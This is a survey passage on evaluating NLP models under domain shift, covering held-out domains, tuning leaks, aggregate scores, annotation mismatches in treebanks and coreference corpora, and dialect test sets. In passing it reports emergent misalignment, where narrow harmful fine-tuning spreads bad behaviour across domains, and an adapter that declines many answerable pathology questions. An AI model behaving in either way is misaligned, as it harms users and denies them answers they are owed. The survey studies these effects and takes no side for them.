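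In these two tasks, the target drop also grows with the distance between the domains' word frequencies (correlations of 0.73 and 0.54), while in four of the other five tasks that correlation is below 0.2. The Ben-David bound gives reason to expect some link between distance and error, and these results suggest that the link appears mainly in tasks where models transfer poorly.

Calderon and colleagues included no challenge sets in their benchmark, so they extrapolated their conclusion about such sets from ordinary shifts in which the new topic was harder. HANS, the set of misleading inference pairs, does not fit that conclusion well. BERT's source drop from MultiNLI to HANS was about 29 points, but its target drop was about 45 points if the reference is the version also trained on HANS-style pairs. Even if that version memorised some templates, HANS was evidently not too hard for BERT to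 learn.

The argument is stronger as a claim about how often models fail, which a HANS score cannot measure. Benchmarks of natural shifts can also exaggerate how badly models generalise. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out Amazon reviews split by product category or date, and Yelp reviews split by user or date, because those shifts caused no appreciable drop. The average gap in WILDS is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance drops under an ordinary change of domain.

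### Leaving one domain out

Leave-one-domain-out testing imitates the situation of someone who has labelled text from several domains and would normally train on all of it. The evaluator trains on every domain but one, tests on the one held out, and repeats this for each domain. This takes as many training runs as the full matrix but gives only one transferred score per domain, so it does not show which source helped. The score also depends on which domains remain in training. If the domains include both telephone calls and face-to-face conversations, holding out one leaves a close substitute in the training data.

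Removing a domain completely can mean removing examples from other domains too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) held out each of ten domains in turn when training an adapter, a small set of added weights that teaches a model to decline questions when the image does not support an answer. Some training groups from other domains used an image from the held-out domain, so they were also removed, leaving between 2,199 and 2,748 of the 3,000 groups.

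On eight of the ten domains, the adapter did about as well as one trained on all ten. Two chest X-ray domains had large errors under both kinds of training, so they are probably hard for the model even when it trains on them. The clearest drawback of holding out a domain was unnecessary refusals. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the adapter declined 59% of the questions it should have answered.

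An evaluator can also hold out two things at once. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written text on combinations where both the kind of text and the language model that wrote it were missing from training. The difficulty of these combinations depended strongly on the kind of text.

### Tuning on the held-out domain

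A developer who chooses settings such as the learning rate by their scores on the held-out domain distorts the test in two ways. First, the best score is partly luck. If 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 70% in the new domain, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the 20 will score about 73.7% on average. Testing the chosen version on fresh examples from the same domain would remove this error. Second, the chosen settings suit this domain, and the developer would not have known to choose them without its labels. This problem would remain even with fresh examples.

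*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured the effect of such choices across seven image datasets. Its software, DomainBed, holds out each domain in turn, tries 20 random settings for each training algorithm and chooses among them by one of three rules. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains for ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples. It also compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. That comparison uses Colored MNIST, handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

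| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Spare examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Choosing settings on the test domain raised the average score for ordinary training by about two points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used separate examples to choose settings and to compute the final score, so this gain came from settings that suited the domain itself. On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ordinary training by almost 12 points when settings are chosen on the test domain, but only matches it when they are chosen on spare examples from the training domains. Averaged over all seven datasets, none of the eight specialised algorithms beat ordinary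 training by more than a point under any of the selection rules.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard choosing settings by their scores on the test domain as valid benchmarking, and they ask researchers who do it to say so. Choosing settings by holding out each training domain in turn gave the lowest scores, although it seems to imitate the real problem most closely. With five domains and 20 settings, it also takes 405 training runs, compared with 100 when researchers choose settings using spare examples from the training domains.

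Koh and colleagues use a third group of domains for these choices. The photographs in their wildlife dataset come from three separate sets of cameras, one for training, one for tuning and one for testing. If the dataset has enough cameras, the developer can test these choices on unfamiliar cameras without using the ones reserved for the final test.

In language processing, the leak often comes from choosing when to stop training. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, notes that developers of neural networks usually check the development set after each pass through the training data and keep the best version. This makes the development score too optimistic for comparing models, so researchers use the test set instead. In a sample of 100 papers from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, half of the 2010 papers had evaluated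 fewer than four new models on test data, but only a quarter of the 2020 papers had. Van der Goot proposes a fourth split, the tune split, for choosing when to stop, so that the development set can be kept for comparing models.

When testing across domains, researchers commonly choose which version of a model to test by its score on the source domain's development set. Calderon and colleagues did this too. In their results, in-domain and average transferred scores settled after a few passes through the training data, but the lowest transferred score in a task often kept fluctuating considerably, so choosing the version on target data could have changed that score substantially. A developer who needs some target data can tune on one target and report results only on the others, a suggestion van der Goot cites from work on transfer between languages.

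On treebanks in nine languages, two parsers scored about the same with and without the tune split, and van der Goot found no significant difference. An addendum that used at most 2,000 training sentences per language also reports no significant difference, but this is hard to reconcile with one parser's printed scores for Chinese, which are 73.2 without the split and 82.5 with it. Both experiments trained and tested on the same treebank, so they do not show how much tuning on the target inflates scores when the training and test domains differ.

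### Pooled, per-domain and worst-domain scores

An evaluator who wants a single figure for several test domains has to decide how much each one counts. A pooled score counts every example equally, so large domains dominate. A per-domain average counts every domain equally, and a worst-domain score reports only the lowest. Suppose two models have these accuracies on 8,000 news items, 1,500 reviews and 500 medical notes:

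| Model | News | Reviews | Medical notes | Pooled | Per-domain average | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 80% | 50% | 86.5% | 73.3% | 50% |
| Q | 86% | 82% | 70% | 84.6% | 79.3% | 70% |

P does better on the pooled score, and Q does better on the other two. The pooled score is the right choice if future text will come in the same proportions and all errors are equally serious. A hospital would want the score for medical notes, and someone who doesn't know which domain comes next might prefer the worst-domain score.

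WILDS uses different averages for different tasks. One task is to recognise toxic online comments. DistilBERT, a small language model, had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but Koh and colleagues also scored toxic and non-toxic comments separately for each of eight demographic groups that the comments mention. The lowest of these scores was 56.0%. A training method that gives more weight to the group with the highest error raised the lowest score to 70.0%.

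For Amazon reviews, where each reviewer is a domain, the main score is the tenth percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which was 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%. Chance would produce some of this gap. If each reviewer had 100 reviews and the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for all of them, the tenth percentile would still be near 66%. The gaps in these two datasets compare an average with a low score from the same results, so they are not source or target drops either.

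The same decision arises when choosing between versions of a model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing by average accuracy can give much worse results than choosing by worst-group accuracy. But choosing by worst-group accuracy requires knowing each example's group, so a method presented as working without group labels should not use them at this stage.

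### Matrices from 2025 and 2026

In several recent matrices, each row represents a small addition to a pretrained model, such as an adapter or a probe. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trains simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect false answers, and tests them on every pair of six domains. Its "transfer gap" is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells, which is the same as the average drop.

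A single average can hide large differences between pairs. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested probes for two properties of a source, its methodology and its numbers, on all pairs of three domains. The score, AUC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In OLMo 3.1 32B, methodology probes scored at least 0.83 on every new domain. In a Qwen model of the same size, they also mostly transferred well, but one pair scored only 0.58. Probes for numbers were near chance on most new domains in both models, and the exceptions involved a domain with distinctive digit formatting. Both kinds of probe were tested on the same domains, so whether a shift is hard depends on what the probe has to detect.

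*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses a matrix of 12 fine-tuning sets to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly elsewhere as well. The sets differ in both task and domain, so the matrix can separate the effects of changing each. In all three models tested, the bad behaviour carried over strongly to new domains within the same task and weakened more when the task changed. A small drop is bad here, because it means that harmful training on one topic affects others.

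*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) trained adapters to make models revise a conclusion after losing the evidence for it. The four domains are separate sets of reasoning problems, and each adapter's final version was chosen using only its own domain. Gains were larger and more consistent in-domain, but gains in other domains varied with the pair of domains, the model and whether the correct answer changed after the retraction.

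## Cross-corpus tests with mismatched annotation guidelines

A model trained on one corpus learns that corpus's annotation guidelines along with its vocabulary and style. If the test corpus follows different guidelines, a prediction may count as an error even though it is consistent with the training labels. The target drop does not control for such mismatches, so several research groups have compared the two corpora's labels, changed the labels, or scored the disputed cases separately.

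### Noun phrases in biomedical text

In 2007, the organisers of a shared task (a competition in which all teams work on the same data) asked for parsers that could adapt from the *Wall Street Journal* to new domains using only unlabelled text. In *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing*, Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues (2007) trained a parser on the *Journal*. It chose the right head for 90% of words in *Journal* text, but for only 84% in biomedical text about cancer.

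They traced much of the drop to noun phrases. The Penn Treebank's annotators kept these flat to save work, so in "the New York State Insurance Department" every other word depends on *Department*. The biomedical treebank gives noun phrases an inner structure. In "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1", the head is *enzyme*, and the last three words name the enzyme. The parser attached every word to *P1-1*, the last noun, as the rules for the Penn Treebank require.

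| Word | Head chosen by the parser | Head in the biomedical treebank |
|---|---|---|
| enzyme | P1-1 | a word outside the phrase |
| glutathione | P1-1 | transferase |
| transferase | P1-1 | P1-1 |
| P1-1 | a word outside the phrase | enzyme |

The parser gets one of these four words right, although a *Journal* annotator would have accepted all four answers.

Dredze and colleagues then gave a simpler parser the correct links between nouns as a hint, and its score on the biomedical text rose from 78% to 87%. They conclude that most of the loss comes from these links. The experiment shows where the errors are but does not establish their cause, because the hint would also repair mistakes on noun phrases that are simply long or unfamiliar. Dredze and colleagues also do not report how much the hint would have raised the score on the *Journal*.

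The error rate on numbers rose by 23 points, compared with 9 points on nouns and 2 on verbs. Biomedical papers contain strings of statistics such as "chi2 test: p=0.014", which the *Journal* lacks, and the biomedical guidelines have conventions for them that the parser could not have learned. But numbers make up less than 4% of the words and nouns make up a third, so nouns added more errors overall.

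Unfamiliar words may also have caused part of the loss. The error rate rose by 4 points for links between two known words, 15 points if one word was unknown and 26 points if both were. Links with an unknown word account for about two thirds of the loss when each case is weighted by how often it occurs. Dredze and colleagues attribute these errors largely to the same noun rules, because most of the unknown words were nouns. But if the rules were the only cause, error rates should have risen about as much for known nouns as for unknown ones, and the paper does not report that comparison.

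The results of the competition fit their explanation. They came third out of 12 teams, within one point of the winner, using a parser with no adaptation. They also tried giving more weight to training sentences that resembled the biomedical text, grouping words that behave alike, and combining several parsers, but none of these methods improved their best parser. All of them try to compensate for differences in the input. A parser can learn from unlabelled text which words are common in the new domain, but not that another project's annotators analyse noun phrases differently.

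### Auditing the tags on shared phrases

Two corpora can disagree even when they nominally follow the same guidelines. The Universal Dependencies treebanks share a set of tags, but separate groups labelled most of them or converted them from older formats. Wisniewski and Yvon (2019), in *How Bad are PoS Taggers in Cross-Corpora Settings?*, developed a way to find the disagreements without relabelling everything:

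1. Find every sequence of words that occurs in both corpora, extended as far as the match allows.
2. Keep the sequences that carry different tags in different places. These are "suspicious repeats".
3. Filter out those that are probably true ambiguities.
4. Recalculate the tagger's error rate without the mistakes it made in the remaining repeats.

The third step is necessary because some words can belong to more than one class. In French, *la porte* can mean "the door" or "carries her", so both taggings are correct. Wisniewski and Yvon use two filters. One keeps only long repeats, since a longer context leaves less ambiguity. The other keeps a repeat only if the two corpora never tag it the same way. A truly ambiguous phrase should appear with both taggings in at least one corpus, whereas if the conventions differ, the corpora should have no tagging in common. For example, one English treebank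 tags *president* and *States* in "president of the United States" as proper nouns, and another tags them as common nouns.

They checked the filters by hand on two English treebanks:

| Filter | Suspicious repeats kept | Real inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,507 | – |
| The corpora never agree | 580 | 407 (70%) |
| At least three words | 214 | 153 (71%) |
| At least four words | 28 | 22 (79%) |

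The strictest filter is the most precise, but it keeps only about 1% of the suspicious repeats. The filter for complete disagreement can also miss real inconsistencies. For example, one treebank always tags *n't* as a particle, while the other tags it as either a particle or an adverb, so the two partly agree.

To measure how inconsistent tags affect scores, Wisniewski and Yvon checked all the suspicious repeats between the training set of one French treebank and the test set of another, FTB, and corrected almost 2,000 tags. The tagger's error rate on FTB fell from 6.78% to 5.11%, so inconsistent tags had caused about a quarter of its apparent mistakes.

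The share of the drop between corpora that this explains depends on the in-domain score used for comparison. Wisniewski and Yvon report an in-domain error of 4.51% alongside this experiment, but in their matrix of French taggers the error is 3.7% for GSD, which appears to be the training treebank, and 2.8% for FTB.

| In-domain error | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Share removed |
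|---|---|---|---|
| 4.51% (given with the experiment) | 2.27 | 0.60 | 74% |
| 3.7% (GSD, for the source drop) | 3.08 | 1.41 | 54% |
| 2.8% (FTB, for the target drop) | 3.98 | 2.31 | 42% |

The drop almost vanishes on the first figure, but more than half of it remains on the last. Wisniewski and Yvon point out that the correction understates the effect of labelling, because they changed tags only inside shared sequences and left the same inconsistency wherever a word occurred in just one of the corpora.

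The recalculated error rate in the fourth step errs in the opposite direction. It is

ε_ignoring = (all errors − errors in suspicious repeats) / all words

The formula leaves out errors in suspicious repeats but keeps the words in the denominator, so it counts every one of those words as correctly tagged. Suppose a tagger makes 70 errors in 1,000 words, 40 of them in suspicious repeats, and inconsistent tags caused only 28 of those 40. The error rate should then fall from 7.0% to 4.2%, but the formula gives 3.0%. It leaves out the 12 errors on truly ambiguous words, which are among the hardest to tag. It also ignores a mistake on any other word in the repeat, even one tagged the same way in both corpora.

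With the filter for complete disagreement, this score was better than the in-domain score in more than 43% of combinations of training and test set. The comparison is uneven because the in-domain score is not adjusted for inconsistent annotation within a treebank. In each of the English treebanks, between 8% and 12% of the repeats of three or more words had inconsistent tags. Wisniewski and Yvon therefore treat the recalculated error only as a lower bound.

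The audit is also of little use when two corpora share few phrases. Taggers trained on modern French treebanks got between 45% and 56% of words wrong in a treebank of medieval French. Differences in spelling and grammar are likely causes, but shared phrases are too rare to show how much differences in labelling contribute.

### Seven datasets and several definitions of coreference

Annotation projects in coreference resolution disagree about what the task is, whereas taggers at least have an agreed list of word classes. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2024) compares seven English datasets using a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, which is the concept a researcher wants to measure, and its operationalisation, which is the procedure that turns the concept into data. Coreference datasets can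 differ in either.

They trained models on the three largest datasets: OntoNotes, PreCo (texts from reading comprehension exams) and Phrase Detectives (mostly Wikipedia and fiction, labelled by players of an online game). The table gives some differences between the datasets.

| Expressions | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mentions of *dogs* in general | Usually not linked | Linked | Linked |
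| *he* and *the teacher* in "he is the teacher" | Not linked | Linked | Marked, but not as coreference |
| *Abe* and *the chef* in "Abe, the chef" | Marked, but not as coreference | Linked | Marked, but not as coreference |
| A verb and a noun for the same event | Can be linked | Not linked | Not linked |
| A modifier inside a compound, such as *Taiwan* in "Taiwan authorities" | Linked only if it is a proper noun | Linked | No explicit restriction |

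Porada and colleagues define two gaps. Let f be the model's score, X the in-domain test data, X̂ the out-of-domain test data, and the subscript t one type of coreference:

aggregate gap = |f(X) − f(X̂)|

type gap = |f(X_t) − f(X̂_t)|

If models merely found the new text harder, we might expect a similar gap for most types. A much larger gap on exactly the types that the datasets define differently suggests that the definitions contribute to it. The aggregate gap is the size of the source drop. The next table also uses their results to make a target-drop comparison on PreCo's test set for two versions of a system called LingMess. The scores by type are B³ F1, one of the three measures in CoNLL F1. B³ compares the group that the system gives each mention with the mention's true group.

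| Mentions in PreCo's test set | Number | Trained on PreCo | Trained on OntoNotes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (CoNLL F1) | 25,983 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 12.6 |
| All (B³) | 25,983 | 76.3 | 64.2 | 12.1 |
| Copular ("he is the teacher") | 1,410 | 63.7 | 0.8 | 62.9 |
| Compound modifiers | 2,163 | 77.1 | 5.0 | 72.1 |
| Generic | 3,520 | 70.5 | 12.0 | 58.5 |
| Nested ("he himself") | 1,760 | 55.9 | 11.6 | 44.3 |

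The OntoNotes model almost never links *he* with *the teacher*, because its training labels never did. A reader who saw only the first row would miss this and conclude that the model generalises moderately well. The four disputed types make up as much as 34% of the mentions. F1 scores cannot be averaged exactly, but weighted by frequency, the gaps on these four types add up to about 20 points, more than the overall gap of 12. The OntoNotes model is therefore probably about as good as the PreCo model on the undisputed mentions.

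The same conflict appears in reverse when the model trained on PreCo is tested on OntoNotes. The OntoNotes test set has only 12 copular mentions, but the model predicted 1,158, with a precision of 0.4%. For instance, it linked *Professor Zhou Hanhug* with *one of the two honorable guests in the studio*, which PreCo's rules require and OntoNotes's forbid.

Porada and colleagues stress that they have shown only a correlation, since types that differ in definition may also differ in difficulty. Results on the Phrase Detectives test set make difficulty a less likely explanation, at least for generic nouns. The model trained on OntoNotes scored 70.8 overall, while the model trained on Phrase Detectives scored only 44.3, perhaps because players labelled the training set and experts labelled the test set. But on generic mentions, the Phrase Detectives model, whose training labels include them, scored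 44.4 and the OntoNotes model scored 8.3.

Different definitions can also change the ranking of models. LinkAppend, a system with 13 billion parameters, and LingMess were both trained on OntoNotes. LinkAppend had the higher CoNLL F1 on four of the five datasets with other guidelines, but LingMess scored higher on LitBank, a corpus of literature (65.5 to 64.3). LitBank's annotators marked only pronouns and six categories of entity, such as people and places, so LingMess's tendency to mark fewer expressions than LinkAppend, which usually lowers its score, may have helped. The difference is small and the LitBank test set has only ten documents, so it could also be due to chance.

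*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, uses the reversal as an example of poor convergent validity, because tests of the same ability should rank systems in the same order. Porada also asks researchers to establish how each dataset defines coreference before comparing scores across datasets. But PreCo's annotation guidelines are not public, so Porada and colleagues had to infer its definition from the published description and the data.

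### One apostrophe and three points

A small difference in annotation rules can change a model's score by several points. In *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution*, Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues (2021) tested models on eight coreference datasets, including one of questions from Quiz Bowl, a trivia competition. Toshniwal (2022) examined the errors more closely in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*. OntoNotes and PreCo include the possessive ending in a mention (*John's*), while Quiz Bowl and LitBank leave it out (*John*). This difference accounted for about 48% of the OntoNotes-trained model's errors in mention boundaries. When Toshniwal removed the endings from the model's output, its score rose from 37.2 to 40.7.

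Quiz Bowl also marks entities mentioned only once, which OntoNotes does not. The table separates these from groups of two or more mentions. The group and overall scores are CoNLL F1.

| Training data | Single mentions (F1) | Groups of two or more | Overall | Overall, endings stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 0.7 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 40.7 |
| PreCo | 29.2 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| LitBank | 44.9 | 41.8 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
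| All three | 6.1 | 44.4 | 37.6 | 41.0 |

The model trained on LitBank has the best overall score before the endings are stripped, but the worst score on groups of two or more, the only ones that require linking. LitBank and Quiz Bowl mark similar kinds of entity, so training on LitBank teaches the model which expressions to mark. After the endings are stripped, the model trained on PreCo matches the LitBank model.

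Another of the eight datasets is television dialogue in which annotators marked only people. In one scene from *Friends*, the model correctly grouped several uses of *that* referring to a character's way of speaking. This group would have been right under the OntoNotes guidelines, but here it counted as an error.

### Pooling corpora for training

Training on several corpora at once may not correct a model that has learned the wrong annotation rules. On Quiz Bowl, the model trained on all three corpora scored 10 points lower than the one trained on PreCo alone, presumably because it had learned from OntoNotes to leave single mentions unmarked.

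Toshniwal and colleagues tried to resolve this conflict by changing the training data. They trained a mention detector on OntoNotes, then took its most confident predictions that annotators had left unmarked and added them to the training labels as single-mention entities. With 60,000 of these "pseudo-singletons", the pooled model's score on Quiz Bowl rose from 37.6 to 41.8, still below that of the model trained on PreCo alone. The pooled model beat the best version trained on OntoNotes by an average of 7.9 points across all eight datasets, but by only 0.4 across the five absent from training, so pooling mostly taught it the annotation rules of the three corpora it had seen.

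The pooled model left out possessive endings on LitBank, as LitBank's rules require, but included them on Quiz Bowl, which has the same rule. It had apparently learned to recognise LitBank's kind of text and apply the matching convention. It had no such clue for a new corpus like Quiz Bowl, so it used the convention of most of its training data.

*Investigating heterogeneous protein annotations toward cross-corpora utilization* describes a similar problem with three biomedical corpora annotated for protein names. Adding the other corpora to the training data lowered F1 by about 12% on one corpus, AIMed, and by 6% on another, GENETAG. The paper traces the losses to differences in how the corpora define a protein. GENETAG's label also covers genes, DNA and RNA, while the label in the third corpus, GENIA, does not. AIMed concentrates on individual proteins that interact with one another, which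 explains more than half of its disagreements with GENIA.

For people who use such tools, a difference in definition can matter as much as a failure to generalise. A biologist who wants only proteins is poorly served by a system that also returns genes, even if it follows its training labels faithfully. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* makes this case for cross-corpus tests, since users' documents and concepts rarely match the training corpus. In one of its comparisons, a tool that links chemical names to database entries scored 96.6 on its own corpus and 43.4 on another. A score like that is a fair warning to users, but it doesn't show developers what to fix. In the same comparison, one gene tool did better on the new corpus than on its own. This was because about 96% of the genes in the new corpus were human, compared with 48% in the tool's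 own corpus, and genes from many species are harder to tell apart.

### Relabelling, mapping and scoring by type

The most direct remedy is to relabel the text under one set of rules. In *ezCoref* (2022), crowd workers relabelled 240 passages from seven English coreference datasets. Their tutorial covered only cases that the datasets treat alike, and the workers still agreed with the experts' labels more than 90% of the time. They also agreed unanimously on some cases that the datasets treat differently, such as generic pronouns and appositives. Simple rules can therefore produce consistent labels for the uncontroversial cases, but someone still has to decide how to label the disputed ones.

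Annotators can also gradually make the labels in two corpora more consistent. *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?* (2023) follows two English treebanks, GUM and the English Web Treebank (EWT), as their maintainers revised them. The parsers trained on GUM used the same documents in each version, so the changes in their scores come from the labels and not from new text. Between two versions, the labelled attachment score on EWT rose from 81.8 to 84.3 for parsers trained on GUM, but only from 90.2 to 90.9 for parsers trained on EWT. The gap between them shrank by about a fifth, to 6.6 points, so about that much of the original gap came from inconsistencies that the maintainers have since removed, and others may remain.

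Relabelling is slow, so researchers are trying to use language models for some of it. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) refines a biomedical corpus's existing guidelines on 10 documents, then tests how well a model labels 100 others using the refined guidelines. A model that follows written guidelines could in principle switch to the test corpus's rules without retraining.

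Mapping existing labels to a shared set takes less work than relabelling the text. *Universal NER v2* (2026) combines newly labelled text with existing datasets in Norwegian, Slovenian and Romanian, converted to three types of name (persons, locations and organisations). Annotators of the new text marked all other names as "other", and the release omits these. Such a mapping makes the types comparable but loses detail, and it cannot restore distinctions that the original annotators never made. If one project labelled *Washington* as a location in "Washington passed a law" and another labelled it as an organisation, the mapping leaves both labels unchanged.

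A system can read several corpora in the same file format and still face different annotation rules in each. CorefUD, a collection of coreference corpora in a shared format, has grown to 33 datasets in 19 languages, according to *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026). But *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) warns that the collection is "not fully harmonized with respect to annotation guidelines". Its maintainers preserve each corpus's original annotation as far as they can.

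Scoring by type, as Porada and colleagues did, changes no labels and lets readers set aside the types that the corpora define differently. The evaluator has to know these differences beforehand and find the relevant mentions. Porada and colleagues used an automatic parser to find them in five of the seven datasets. Scores on rare types are also erratic. One model scored 100 on the compound modifiers in a set of television transcripts, which contained only seven. Porada and colleagues advise against scoring only what all the corpora have in common, because the common part is hard to determine and would still lack a clear definition.

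### Converting GUM to OntoNotes rules

A program can convert a corpus with richer labels to a simpler annotation scheme by deleting or adjusting what the simpler scheme leaves out. *OntoGUM* (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021) does this with GUM, whose annotators marked everything that OntoNotes marks and more, and also analysed the grammar of every sentence. The resulting test set follows OntoNotes rules and contains 168 documents in 12 genres.

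The companion paper *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021) explains the conversion rules. One rule removes the second phrase in pairs like *he* and *the teacher*, which the program identifies from the verb *to be* in the grammatical analysis. Another applies to indefinite phrases, which in OntoNotes cannot refer back to anything. In one story, GUM's annotators had put *home*, *a farm several miles outside of town* and *the farm* in one group. The program splits the group before *a farm*, which becomes the first mention in a new group. It removes single mentions last, because the earlier steps create new ones. Converting in the opposite direction would need human work, since OntoNotes does not record the single mentions that GUM requires.

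Three annotators, including a member of the original OntoNotes project, checked the program by labelling three documents from scratch under the OntoNotes guidelines. The converted labels matched theirs with a CoNLL F1 of about 92, roughly the level of agreement between human annotators on OntoNotes. After discussing the differences, the annotators found only 8 conversion errors in 371 mentions. Unless those three documents were unusually easy, conversion errors can explain very little of a large drop in score.

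Scores still fell sharply. In the table, the results for the first two systems come from Zhu and colleagues, and those for the other two come from Porada and colleagues, who used a later version of OntoGUM.

| System | OntoNotes | OntoGUM | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's rule-based system | 57.8 | 39.7 | 18.1 |
| SpanBERT system | 79.6 | 64.6 | 15.0 |
| LingMess | 80.9 | 66.7 | 14.2 |
| LinkAppend | 83.3 | 70.7 | 12.6 |

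The strongest evidence that labelling mismatch does not explain everything comes from texts labelled under the same guidelines. The GENTLE team labelled new genres under GUM's guidelines, and coreference performance still dropped by a large margin. In biomedical text, *A corpus of full-text journal articles is a robust evaluation tool* reports that tools perform differently, sometimes drastically so, on the abstracts and bodies of the same articles, although annotators labelled both under identical guidelines.

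Zhu and colleagues interpret the drop on OntoGUM as a lack of generalisation, or hidden overfitting to OntoNotes. But the rule-based system, which never trained on OntoNotes's coreference labels, lost more points than any trained system. That could mean OntoGUM is harder, although the rule-based system also depends on tools for tagging words and recognising names that work best on newswire. Training a model on OntoGUM would let researchers measure the target drop and help settle the question, but Zhu and colleagues considered the corpus too small for that, at about a tenth the size of OntoNotes.

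Scores on individual genres do not track their similarity to the training text. The SpanBERT system scored 73.3 on video blogs, which are quite unlike anything in OntoNotes, and 60.6 on news, which makes up about 30% of that corpus. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the share of pronouns matters more. Two thirds of the mentions in the video blogs are pronouns, compared with a fifth in the news. The system also received the correct speaker for each line of the video blogs, information that real users would seldom have.

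OntoGUM applies the OntoNotes rules slightly differently from OntoNotes itself. The conversion removes links between a phrase and a pronoun inside it, such as *the bed itself* and *itself*. Porada and colleagues found that models trained on OntoNotes often predict such links, and judged many of these predictions to be correct. In his thesis, Porada suggests that the difference may arise because people labelled OntoNotes directly, while a program produced OntoGUM.

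These differences are probably too rare to account for most of the drop. LingMess's B³ score fell by about 34 points on both generic mentions and compound modifiers, compared with 14 points overall. But together with nested mentions, these types make up only 235 of OntoGUM's 2,707 test mentions. Weighted by frequency, their losses account for about 3 of the 14 points. The other 11 must come from harder text, a failure to generalise, or labelling differences that nobody has yet looked for.

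## Test sets from real dialects and regional varieties

Speakers of two dialects can say the same thing in different words, so a dialect test can in principle keep the content constant and change only the language. That would remove much of the doubt about whether the new text is simply harder, which remains after a test on new genres or another project's corpus. Few collections of real dialect come close to this. The dialect texts usually also differ from the standard ones in topic, source and names, and different teams have often labelled them.

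### Deciding what belongs to a variety

The easiest evidence of a writer's dialect to collect is their location. Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, collected Google reviews of places in Australia, India and the United Kingdom and treated each review as an example of the local English. They left out tourist attractions because visitors write many of those reviews. Two of the researchers, one a native speaker of British English and the other of Indian English, tried to identify the variety of a sample of reviews from the text alone. Their agreement was only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.19), mainly because Australian and British reviews look similar. A score for "Australian English" on such data may therefore measure little more than how well a model handles reviews of Australian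 places.

An expert can label dialects by judging the language itself. In *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022), a linguist listened to each politician's longest sentence and assigned the speaker to one of five regions, or to "unknown". Large collections often use an automatic dialect identifier instead. *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification* (Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2023) found that such tools have serious trouble with Arabic recordings from unfamiliar domains. A test set gathered with them may therefore contain mainly speech whose dialect they identify easily.

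A model can also identify a dialect from place names and other local references, without knowing anything about the dialect itself. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to identify the variety of English in real conversations. Its designers removed text with clues such as *Sydney* or *Naira*, the Nigerian currency, and text with no dialect markers. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but the remaining conversations are less typical of how people talk.

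### Keeping speakers and stories on one side

Many dialect corpora contain a lot of speech from few people. The corpus in *Finnish Dialect Identification* (2021) comes from 50 booklets, each with about two hours of transcribed speech by two people from one municipality. The experimenters shuffled the sentences and put 70% in the training set. If a test speaker has ten other sentences in the corpus, the probability that none of them is in the training set is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Practically every test speaker therefore also appears in the training set. The model can learn to associate a speaker's voice or favourite phrase with a place, so a high score doesn't show whether it recognises dialects or individuals.

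A speaker-disjoint split puts everything a person said in either the training set or the test set. *North Sámi Dialect Identification with Self-supervised Speech Models* (2023) uses both a random 80–20 split and a speaker-disjoint split that holds out three speakers from each of four dialects. Holding out speakers works well only if there are enough of them. In the Finnish corpus, it would leave one person per municipality for training and one for testing, too few to separate the local dialect from personal habits.

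*STT4SG-350* (2023), a corpus of Swiss German speech, has at least eight test speakers for each of seven dialect regions. Speakers from all seven regions recorded the same 3,515 test sentences, so a model cannot score worse on one region merely because that region's sentences were harder. None of the test speakers or sentences appear in the training set.

Written text needs similar care, because articles about one event share names and phrases. The Norwegian corpus is split by whole parliamentary meetings instead of single sentences. This keeps each debate in one part of the split, although the same politician may still speak in more than one part.

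### English-language news from five regions

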